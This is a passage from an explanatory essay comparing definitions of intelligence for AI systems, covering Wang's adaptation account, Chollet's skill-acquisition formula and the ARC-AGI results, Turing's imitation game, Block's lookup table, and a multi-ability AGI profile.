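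| Time | Fixed machine (orders an hour) | Learner (orders an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 20 |
| Week 7 | 90 | 55 |
| Week 14 | 90 | 90 |
| Week 20, old boxes | 90 | 120 |
| Week 20, new boxes | 30 | 40 |
| Week 30 | 30 | 90 |

The learner matched the fixed machine's packing rate in week 14, since 20 + 14 × 5 = 90. By Wang's standard, it was the more intelligent machine from the first day, even though it then packed less than a quarter as many orders. The warehouse manager might not care about that. If the boxes had stayed the same, the learner would have needed until week 28 to match the fixed machine's total output, because it had to make up its shortfall from the first 14 weeks.

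The new boxes reduce both machines' performance. After ten weeks, the machine that learns is back at 90, while the fixed machine will stay at 30 until somebody reprograms it.

Wang concedes that a fixed system is usually simpler and more efficient when nothing changes, or when things change predictably. He says flexibility can only make things worse in that case. A manager who expected to use the same boxes throughout a six-month contract should have bought only fixed machines. Learning doesn't help in a completely unpredictable environment either. If a new box arrived every four weeks and slowed the learner by 20 orders an hour each time, the learner would lose everything it had gained since the last box. Intelligence is an advantage only in between, where the environment changes but not too fast or too drastically.

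Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, expresses the same idea mathematically. If *S*(*t*) is a system's problem-solving ability at time *t*, which Wang would call "skill" or "expertise", its intelligence is closer to the rate of change, *S*′(*t*). For an ordinary program, *S*′(*t*) is zero. In machine learning as usually practised, it is positive during training and then falls towards zero as the model settles. In a system that never stops adapting, it stays positive and roughly constant.

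The two quantities are easy to confuse because they go together in people. Babies start with similar abilities, so a child who can do more than others at ten has generally learned faster. The original intelligence quotient relied on this. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. This connection doesn't hold for computers, because their starting points differ so much. Nobody can tell from the fixed machine's 90 orders an hour whether it learned to pack or a programmer wrote the routine.

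The slope is less straightforward than the graph suggests. A chess grandmaster whose rating has not moved for twenty years has a slope of zero in chess, but nobody would say that the grandmaster has no intelligence. Wang can answer that intelligence is a general ability, so the grandmaster needs a new task, such as learning Portuguese. He does recommend varied tests that measure improvement over time. But a system then has many slopes, one for each task, and someone has to decide how to combine them. Wang accepts that every choice of test problems introduces some bias and that no single test can settle how intelligent a system is. (François Chollet, an AI researcher who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, has proposed a more precise way of measuring it.)

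### The 2020 commentaries

In 2020, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a set of responses to Wang's definition. In one of them, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin agree with Wang that completing tasks is not enough for intelligence. They use the term "Resilient Idiot" for an animal like the nematode worm, which gets by in a stable environment with simple strategies. But they think his definition excludes two kinds of system that people would call intelligent.

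Crosby and Shevlin use two cases to argue that success at tasks should count for more in Wang's definition. The first is the "Resilient Expert", which has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short. Their example is a bee that finds its way home by using landmarks and the position of the sun, reading the polarisation of light when the sky is overcast, and tracking its own speed and direction. The second is the "Fragile Genius", such as a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably get fed or dressed. Crosby and Shevlin say most modern people are fragile geniuses, because without their culture and technology they would struggle to find food or build a shelter.

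The composer largely fits Wang's definition, because learning to write symphonies takes a great deal of adaptation, if only in music, and Wang never required adaptation to succeed everywhere. The bee is a mixed case because it has to learn the landmarks around its own hive. Crosby and Shevlin's strongest case is an imagined expert with plentiful knowledge in every domain. If this expert learned what it knows and could still learn more, Wang could say that it can adapt but rarely needs to. If its makers built in all its knowledge and it can't learn, Wang has to call it instinctive. Crosby and Shevlin would still call it intelligent, and no further facts about the expert would settle who is right.

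Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, objects that Wang's sentence can't be understood on its own, because readers need two and a half pages of explanation to learn what "insufficient knowledge and resources" means. Stone argues that the definition therefore fails Wang's own test of exactness. Stone also favours a "big tent" in which many definitions coexist, and dislikes the use of narrow ones to decide what "counts" as AI.

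Wang already grants much of the second point in his paper. He writes that no working definition is the correct one and that definitions other than his have value, although he thinks they define separate fields that share a name for historical reasons. Stone's preferred definition describes AI as a science and a set of technologies inspired by how people sense, learn, reason and act. This describes the field well, but it can't be used to judge whether a particular program is intelligent.

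The complaint about exactness is harder to dismiss, because whether a system's knowledge is sufficient depends on what someone counts as its task. A thermostat has all the knowledge it needs to compare two temperatures, but hardly any of what it would need to keep a family comfortable. Wang would say that the thermostat can only take on the narrower task, so it isn't open. That excludes the thermostat, but every system is restricted in what it can take in, and Wang doesn't say how much restriction is too much.

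In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, which shares its title with McCarthy's essay, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport challenges the contrast between intelligence and computation. He objects that Wang defines only "intelligence" and ignores "artificial". He also disputes Wang's picture of traditional programs as doing something in a predetermined correct way. AI programs have always used heuristics, which Rapaport defines as algorithms for one problem whose solutions are good enough for another. The route optimiser fits this definition, since it follows an exact procedure to find a good route when nobody can compute the best one. Rapaport would rather define AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable.

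Wang agrees that NARS runs on algorithms, but he says that they specify only the small steps and that how NARS combines them depends on its memory and the time available, so it may never solve a problem the same way twice. This answer preserves the difference between systems that change and systems that don't, but it gives less support to the claim that intelligence is something other than computation. *Intelligence as adaptation* allows that a computer could be adaptive even if its starting state and experience together determined everything it does. A fixed rule would determine such a machine's behaviour from its whole history, yet its response to any one problem would keep changing, so whether it counts as fixed depends on the level of description.

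Legg and Wang disagreed even before the 2020 exchange over whether a definition of intelligence should mention resource limits. *Intelligence under restriction* replies that a limited system doesn't necessarily become more like an unlimited one as it gets more resources. Wang adds in his later paper that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied.

Neither point fully answers Legg and Hutter's example of a vastly more powerful kind of computer. If such a machine could do anything a genius can do, and more, many people would consider it intelligent, even if it worked by checking every possibility.

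### Wang and Sutton on language models

Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, Wang argued in his essay *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?* that such models are useful but fundamentally different from an intelligent system, because imitating human language is not enough for intelligence. The models learn what people are likely to say in a given context. An intelligent system, in his view, uses language to get something done and speaks from its own point of view.

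Wang's main evidence was that ChatGPT reasoned unevenly. Anyone who knows that A is B and that B is C can conclude that A is C, whatever the letters stand for. ChatGPT handled many such inferences well and got badly confused by others, often depending on how much training data it had on the subject. Wang concluded that it was copying the way people talk when they reason. He also expected that models like it would probably not help with problems beyond what people already agreed on. This turned out to be wrong, as language models have since proved theorems that no human had proved.

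Wang says little in his essay about the objection that follows most directly from his definition, which is that a model with fixed weights stops learning when its training ends. Xu makes this point about machine learning in general: a typical system shows intelligence during training but none when people test it afterwards. Xu's definition is more lenient than Wang's because it requires only limited resources, not insufficient ones, so ordinary machine learning qualifies during training. The objection applies however capable the model is. Even a model that could prove famous conjectures would be instinctive if nothing it did one day could affect what it did the next. The objection leaves open whether improvement within a single conversation, or through notes the model can reread, counts as adaptation.

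Sutton supports this argument even though he doesn't share Wang's definition. In his contribution to the 2020 exchange, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, he defended the view that intelligence is about achieving goals. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to imitate what people say rather than finding out what happens when they act. He said they have no goal in the outside world, so nothing that happens can show them they were wrong. He wants agents that learn continually from their own experience, as animals do, with no separate training phase.

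Developers have partly met Sutton's complaint by training language models with rewards for correct answers, which gives the models something to succeed or fail at. But this training too normally happens before release, so Sutton and Wang would still object that the model people use doesn't learn from what happens to it. For Wang, this means the model lacks intelligence by definition. Sutton's definition doesn't imply this, so his objection also depends on the claim that a system can't get very far towards its goals without learning from experience. That claim is a prediction about what systems that don't learn this way will be able to do, and evidence could show it to be false.

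### Whether the definition describes or legislates

Wang's definition matches a good deal of ordinary usage. Dictionaries regularly mention learning or adaptation, and the AI effect suggests that many people stop calling a program intelligent when they find that it only follows its designers' solution. But the AI effect is weaker evidence than Wang, Thórisson and Xu suppose, because Dennett's account of goals, which Sutton adopted, predicts the same reaction. On that account, people who understand a mechanism no longer need to think of it as pursuing anything. A study could separate the two explanations by testing how people react to a program that keeps learning by a method they fully understand. If they stopped calling that program intelligent too, the AI effect would have little to do with adaptation.

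People who have thought about intelligence also use the word differently. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with their colleagues Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen, argued in *Nature* that some existing AI systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Even if they mean something different by the word than Wang does, he can hardly claim that they don't know how to use it.

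Cases of severe amnesia are harder for the definition to handle. After a brain injury, some people can no longer form lasting memories of new events but still reason and talk much as they did before. Few of their friends would say that they had lost their intelligence. Wang could reply that such people still adapt from one minute to the next, by following a conversation or correcting a mistake. This seems right, but it means that even a brief change can count as adaptation, and his definition doesn't say how long the change must last.

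For ordinary software, Wang is prescribing how to use the word "intelligent", as he acknowledges by calling his definition a proposal. Many people would call a program that plans routes better than any dispatcher at least somewhat intelligent, as McCarthy did with programs whose workings researchers fully understood. Wang asks them to call it skilled instead, and to keep "intelligent" for a program that can cope when the roads change and nobody is there to rewrite the program. Test scores don't show whether a program can do this. The distinction matters very little to a buyer with a stable problem, and Wang would recommend the instinctive system to that buyer.

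## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, considers not only whether a system learns, as Wang does, but also how much information it needs to do so. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers who know a task in advance can give a system almost any level of skill at it, either by building in the answers or by supplying so much training data that few situations are new to it.

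Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores a huge number of situations from a video game with a good move for each. In a new situation, it copies the move from the most similar stored one. With enough data, the table can play any video game well, but adding data never makes it better at situations unlike the ones it has stored. OpenAI Five, a neural network that trained on 45,000 years of play, beat top human players at the video game Dota 2. But it could only play a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public getting to play against it, people who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

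Like Wang, Chollet thinks skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in programs. He considers a finished chess program no more intelligent than a written proof.

### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". A system scores well if it turns little prior knowledge and little experience into skill at tasks that differ from what it has already met. Slightly simplified, his formula is:

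$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

The scope is the set of tasks, *T*, that the formula averages over. Chollet thinks a score means nothing without a scope, because no system can handle every conceivable task. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules at finding the longest route.

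The threshold $\theta_T$ is the skill level that counts as solving a task, and $\omega_T$ is the value somebody places on solving it. People choose both. A researcher interested in human-like intelligence would set $\omega_T$ to zero for tasks that don't matter to people.

*C* is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback through which the system learns, and $p_C$ is the probability of that curriculum. The sum includes only curricula that lead the system to the required skill, so a system that reaches it only half the time scores lower.

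The last three terms depend on the length of the shortest program that does a task, an idea Legg and Hutter also use to weight environments. Chollet starts from the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Generalisation difficulty, *GD*, is the share of that program someone would still have to write if they already had the system in its starting state and the shortest program that solves the training examples perfectly.

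Suppose a system learns that −0.75 belongs to class A and 0.15 to class B. The shortest rule that fits both examples is that positive numbers are B. If −0.1 then turns out to be B, that rule fails, but a longer program that stores the examples and copies the class of the nearest one gives the correct answer. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires extra information that the simplest summary of past data omits.

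Priors, *P*, are the share of the solution that the system's starting state supplies. Irrelevant knowledge barely counts, so knowing about opera hardly lowers the score of a system learning chess. Experience, *E*, is the relevant information that is new to the system at each step, added up over the curriculum. If a slow learner has to see the same fact ten times, each exposure adds to *E* and lowers its score.

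A simplified example shows how these terms combine. Two systems reach the same skill at one task, which has a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 for both. Priors and experience are measured in hundredths of the solution program. The third row adds a system with most of the solution built in.

| System | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 10 | 90 | 0.5 / 100 = 0.005 |
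| Fast learner | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 / 20 = 0.025 |
| Mostly built in | at most 0.1 | 90 | 10 | at most 0.001 |

The fast learner needed a ninth of the slow learner's experience but scores only five times as high, because both also pay for their priors. The third system pays twice for what its makers built in. Its priors increase the bottom of the fraction, and they also reduce the top, since a system that starts with 90% of the solution has at most 10% left to work out. (In the full formula, difficulty also depends on the curriculum, so the two learners would not usually face exactly the same difficulty.)

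If developers build the whole solution into a system, the difficulty is zero and so is the score. The delivery-route optimiser scores about zero at planning routes because its program contained the method for handling tomorrow's stops from the start. Legg and Hutter's measure instead ranks a system with all the answers built in above one that has to learn them.

### Who or what is the learner

Chollet's formula applies to the "intelligent system", which is whatever does the learning. For each task, the system produces a "skill program", which has skill but no intelligence. In one of his examples, a method for building and training neural networks is the intelligent system, and a finished network that plays one game is the skill program. The medical image classifier is a skill program too. Testing it on scans measures its skill but gives little evidence of how efficiently the training process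 that produced it learned.

It is harder to say whether a language model is an intelligent system or a skill program. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run contests based on his test, described earlier language models as stores of small programs that they fetch and apply. OpenAI's o3 instead seemed to write a new program for each task, in the form of a chain of reasoning in ordinary language. On this account, the released model is an intelligent system, and each chain of reasoning is a skill program. But the training process and the laboratory that designed it also learned.

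| If the learner is | Its priors include | Its experience includes |
|---|---|---|
| The released model | Everything relevant in its weights | The examples in the task |
| The training process | The network's design and the learning algorithm | All the training data |
| The laboratory | What its staff already knew | The training data, failed attempts and earlier test results |

The same correct answer can therefore get three different scores. Chollet's definition doesn't specify which is right, so anyone who applies it to a product has to decide what counts as part of the system. For a customer with an unfamiliar problem and no access to the laboratory, it makes most sense to treat the released model as the learner.

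A system may handle a case that is new to it because its developers had seen similar cases and prepared it for them. To account for this in part, Chollet wants tests of intelligence to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published his definition with such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task usually has about three pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets credit only if every cell of the answer is right. In one task, a diagonal line grows until it hits a red obstacle, then bounces off. In another, the answer is whichever shape appears most often.

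The design controls the terms of the formula without calculating them. Every test-taker gets the same few examples, which limits experience within the task. Each task has its own rule, and some tasks are secret, so developers can't prepare answers in advance. Chollet allowed only priors he believed people are born with, which he took from a psychological theory called core knowledge. They include the persistence of objects and their effects on each other through contact, the pursuit of goals, small numbers, and basic geometry such as symmetry and being inside or outside. The tasks therefore contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things.

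Scores rose slowly at first. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the secret tasks, mainly by brute-force search. The record was still about 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. Contestants that year passed 50% with systems that adapted to each task during the test, for example by training a network further on the task's examples. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

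ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format, but its tasks typically combine several rules. One task requires cropping the grid to a framed area, resizing the coloured objects and fitting each into the hole of the same shape. ARC Prize tested tasks on more than 400 people and kept a task for evaluation only if at least two of them solved it. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* gives the average human score as 60%.

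ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores up to November 2026, shows how quickly models caught up. The table combines these scores with earlier ones from the foundation, which also ran some older systems on the new tasks.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Winner of the first contest | 17% | 1.6% |
| 2024 | Winner of that year's contest | 56% | 2.5% |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, with extra computation | 87.5% | – |
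| Spring 2025 | o3 as released, medium setting | 53% | 3% |
| End of 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

(The 2020 winner's 17% comes from a different set of secret tasks than its 20% in the contest.)

OpenAI went from 3% to 95.8% by replacing its models several times, drawing on the experience it gathered along the way, so the gain was the laboratory's and not any single model's. Outsiders can also contribute. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness by the company Poetiq that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% without changing the model's weights, while the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a task. If the harness is part of the system, the system's priors include what Poetiq's engineers knew about such puzzles.

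### How much of the scores developers bought

These scores would be strong evidence of efficient learning if the models had never encountered similar tasks, which ARC Prize doubts. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how models can gain this experience even when the test tasks are kept secret. A developer can have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, which might leave the model little to work out during the test. In 2019, Chollet tried to choose tasks for which new data would be hard to generate, so this method would undo one of his main controls on experience.

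ARC Prize believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain numbers, called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta" in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours for these numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

This shows that Gemini had seen ARC material, which is unsurprising because many of the tasks have been public since 2019. It doesn't show how much practice raised the score, since a model that knows the format of the tasks still has to solve them. A better test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained on ARC-style puzzles and one not. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training when it announced the result.

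Chollet and Knoop's 2026 report describes CompressARC, a small network with 76,000 weights. The weights are set at random before each puzzle and trained only on that puzzle, for about 20 minutes on a single graphics card, so the system clearly had no earlier practice. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. On the puzzles it can solve, Chollet's formula might well rank it above GPT-6.2 because it starts with so little prior knowledge. That ranking wouldn't extend to the whole test, because Chollet allows efficiency comparisons only between systems that reach the same level of skill.

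### Speed of adaptation

Chollet measures progress against human intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* for dropping that comparison and the word "general". They propose that AI research aim for a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills.

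They argue that human intelligence looks general only because people don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him, so he is good at chess only by human standards. They also think specialists will beat generalists whenever resources are limited, and don't expect one AI to be the best at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry. Finally, they argue that testing AI by what it can already do requires an endless list of tasks, whereas speed of learning is a single quantity.

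Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, and in practice can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims about the brain can be true, even though the two sides disagree about what "general" means. Chollet had already said that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms.

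Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that specialised systems outperform general ones is more substantial, but the ARC results count somewhat against it. At the end of 2025, the best specialised contest entry had scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, while Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model, had scored 37.6%. The comparison isn't even, because Opus cost $2.20 a task and the contest entry $0.20. They also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. Chollet points out that the theorem gives all those problems equal weight, while the problems that arise in our universe are a very unrepresentative sample of them.

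"Speed" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the time or the amount of experience a learner needs. Suppose a program masters a new board game in an hour by playing ten million games against itself, while a person takes a month and two hundred games. The program is faster, but the person needed far less experience, so Chollet would probably call the person more intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues welcome self-play and large-scale simulation, so they would presumably prefer the program. They also want systems to start with broad knowledge of how the world works, because it speeds up learning. Chollet, however, counts any relevant part of that knowledge against the system.

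They admit that they haven't defined which tasks are useful, and say that their argument doesn't depend on it. But a score would depend on the choice of tasks, because a system may learn some quickly and others slowly. Their proposal also still has the problem of identifying the learner. If a company can train a new specialist network in a week, the company adapts quickly even though none of its networks change after training.

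### Scores nobody has calculated

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, for the same reason as Legg and Hutter's, and nobody seems to have produced a convincing estimate for a deployed system. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that he had no figure for the generalisation difficulty of any ARC task, and had not shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else.

He replies that the formula is meant to guide research, and that people can often compare systems without it. If two systems have similar priors and reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent. This works for two networks that start from the same weights, but most people want to make comparisons like the one between a language model and a ten-year-old, whose priors are too different for the method to work.

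### The choice of human priors

ARC assumes that core knowledge is a fair starting point for people and machines, but psychologists haven't settled which knowledge is innate, and Chollet concedes that ARC may not capture it well. In 2019 he called these priors innate, but his position has shifted, and the 2026 report says that children acquire them, typically before the age of four. If children learn them, people also come to the test after years of relevant experience. A defender of language models could say that training gives a model comparable experience. Chollet could answer that a model trains on far more words than any child hears, but that would be a difference of degree.

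The choice of priors in a test also affects which machines do well on it. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a solver they built without a neural network. It searches for short programs, guided by hand-written detectors for core-knowledge patterns, and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks. Those detectors would probably not help on a test based on smells or sonar echoes.

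Chollet responds that every test assumes some knowledge, and that test designers should list these assumptions rather than leave them unstated, as ordinary IQ tests do. He also considers a human frame of reference necessary, because people can only judge the value of tasks they can relate to. This is a good reason to use ARC to measure human-like intelligence, but a low score doesn't show that a system learns slowly in general.

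### Computation and energy

Chollet's formula includes the information a system uses but not the computation or energy. He left those out because he thought efficient use of information was the most useful target for research in 2019, and he suggested that others could add terms for computation, time, energy and risk. Wang, by contrast, sees limited resources as part of what makes intelligence necessary.

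The formula's omission of computation became awkward once people began solving ARC tasks by brute force. Together, the entries in the 2020 contest solved 49% of the secret tasks, mostly by searching through huge numbers of candidate programs. Such a search needs no more examples than a person does, so the formula penalises it only for the building blocks its programmers supplied. Chollet and Knoop's 2025 paper nevertheless treats these solutions as a flaw in the test, and ARC-AGI-2 leaves out tasks vulnerable to brute force. So in practice, Chollet does care how much computation a solution takes.

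After the o3 result, ARC Prize began to require entrants to report efficiency, such as the cost per task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that only 9 of 80 papers had reported both cost and performance. But cost is a rough measure of efficiency. ARC Prize's pages list the cheaper o3 run at $26 a task, while the 2025 paper estimates $200.

The cost of having a person solve a task is even less certain. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that AI has become cheaper than people, because GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 a task, while ARC Prize paid its human testers $5 for each task they solved, plus an attendance fee. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* uses median wages to value a person's time at $0.30–0.60 a task, and concludes that AI systems cost 10 to 100 times as much for comparable performance. However, it also lists a Gemini model that solved 84.7% of ARC-AGI-1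 at $0.17 a task, which is less than its estimate for a person.

ARC Prize used a third method when a model beat the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to these tests. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it assumed the brain uses 20 watts and priced that energy at an electricity rate of $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a person's typical attempt at an ARC-AGI-2 task takes 2.3 minutes and costs about 0.015 cents, far less than any of these commercial models. AlexNot costs even less, at 0.0035 cents a task, but it fails most of the tasks.

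## Intelligence as human-like behaviour, as a set of abilities, or as no single thing

Wang and Chollet focus on how a system gains its abilities. Many people who write about AI ask the simpler question of how a machine compares with a person. Alan Turing compared the two by their conversation, and more recently a large group of researchers compared them by their scores on a list of mental abilities. Others think "intelligence" covers so many things that no such comparison has a single answer. Learning is not the test of intelligence in any of these views, though it can count as one ability among several.

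### Turing's imitation game

In a 1950 paper, Turing, a founder of computer science, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and has to say which is the person. Turing saw no good reason to deny that a machine thinks if judges can't reliably tell it from a person.

Turing treated winning the imitation game as a sufficient sign of thought, so a machine that loses might still think. He allowed that a machine might think in a way very unlike a person's, and then a judge would pick it out easily. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, points out that Turing's paper hardly uses the word "intelligence" after its title. Easwaran finds it natural to read Turing as saying that intelligence consists in behaviour well suited to a range of circumstances, which is close to McCarthy's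 view.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports a March 2025 test in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the real people. An exact imitation of a person would be chosen only half the time. The model apparently matched the judges' idea of how people type better than real people did, which makes the result questionable evidence that it thinks.

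A program can also win because the judges are easy to fool. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, gives the example of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed by exploiting superficial cues in conversation and the gullibility of non-expert judges. Expert judges with more time would make the game harder, but if the judges and the time limit can vary, "passing the Turing test" can mean anything from fooling a volunteer for five minutes to fooling a specialist for a week.

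### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block argued that even perfect conversation doesn't guarantee intelligence. If the game lasts an hour, a judge can only type so much, so the number of possible conversations is finite, and a team of people could in principle write out every sensible one in advance. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly what the two have typed so far and sends the next line. It would do as well as the people who wrote the lines, but it only matches text, so any intelligence in the replies is theirs.

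Block's lookup table already contains every conversation the judge could start, so it never has to handle a really new situation, unlike Chollet's lookup table for video games.

The table would also seem to learn. If the judge mentioned her name in the first minute and asked for it in the fiftieth, the machine would answer correctly, since it looks up the whole conversation so far. If she taught it a card game she had just invented, it would make a beginner's mistakes and then play better. Block's argument therefore counts as much against using conversation to test for learning as against Turing's game.

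The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. Suppose the judge knows only 1,000 words and always sends messages of 20 words. That allows 10<sup>60</sup> different messages. If only one in a billion billion makes sense, 10<sup>42</sup> remain, which gives 10<sup>84</sup> possible pairs of consecutive messages. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so there isn't enough matter for the table, even with one entry per atom.

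Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who used the lookup table in the discussion at Daily Nous, accepts this but thinks it is irrelevant. In his view, the table shows that giving good answers is different from being intelligent, whatever the table's size. He adds that an unintelligent system that generally gives good answers can be much smaller than the universe, and he cites language models as proof.

Maudlin's addition assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he would need to show. Size also matters a great deal when conversation is treated as evidence of intelligence. A machine that fits in a building can't have stored replies to 10<sup>84</sup> conversations, so if it copes with whatever the judge types, it must be working out most of its replies. People may still disagree about whether that counts as intelligence, but they can rule out Block's table as the explanation. Block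 refuted the claim that intelligence simply *is* good conversation, but his argument does very little to weaken the claim that good conversation is evidence of intelligence, which is all that Turing's game needs.

Maudlin also makes an argument that does bear on the evidence. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she knew that many people had been making things that look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, human-like writing is excellent evidence of intelligence in a human, but weaker evidence in a machine that engineers built to produce it. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, goes further and calls it circular to build and evaluate a system with the same tests.

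This is a good objection to judging a model by how thoughtful it sounds, but it is weak where success doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Salvaggio partly concedes this by saying that code either runs or doesn't. Developers can train a model to write convincing nonsense about medicine, but a program that only looks correct will fail when someone runs it.

### A profile of abilities

A test of conversation is narrow, since a machine may converse well but be very bad at following a film. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) therefore test for many abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. The group includes Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

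The definition takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistics on how people's scores on different mental tests tend to correlate. Nearly all the major intelligence tests given to individuals now draw on this theory. The definition uses ten broad abilities, each counting for 10% of the total.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
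|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

"Storage" here means retaining something from recent experience. The sample questions ask for the name of a person the system met yesterday, the main conflict in a film it watched last weekend, and a balance sheet in the format everyone agreed on this week. Both models scored zero on every part of storage. "Retrieval" means recalling what is already in long-term memory, which for these models is mostly what they learned in training. Both models came up with ideas and words quickly but scored zero for avoiding made-up facts.

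Another 1% depends on learning during the test. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by an unexplained rule and is told only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 scored zero on this too. So about 11% of the total score measures learning from experience fairly directly, and perhaps another 4% measures working out rules from examples. The definition gives learning no more weight than hearing, and a model that remembered nothing from one day to the next could score 90%. Learning is still required, because a system must score 100% to count as an AGI.

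It is unclear how to score an agent that keeps notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when developers use a strength to cover for a weakness, such as feeding a model a huge amount of text because it can't store anything. They say this takes a lot of computation and fails for work that builds up over days or weeks, and they suggest a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights instead. But their sample questions test only whether the system remembers. An agent could answer correctly by looking up a shopping list in a file, and an examiner would have to decide whether that counts.

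They describe tasks that anyone can try on a model to estimate a score, rather than supplying a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark. This makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, but two examiners can disagree about a borderline case like the agent's.

### Adding the abilities up

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system with 90% of the available marks for speed and none for memory storage gets 9 points towards its total from those two abilities, and Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues raise much the same worry. They say that a system with a high total and no storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its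 weakest parts, which is inconsistent with defending a score that lets strong parts make up for weak ones.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI (2025)* recalculates the scores with averages that punish gaps. One of these is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so that a single score near zero drags the result down. On the four parts of working memory, GPT-5 scored 100%, 0%, 25% and 50% of the available marks. The ordinary average is 43.8% and the geometric mean is 1.9%. (Strictly, a zero should make the geometric mean zero, so the calculation must treat zeros as very small numbers.)

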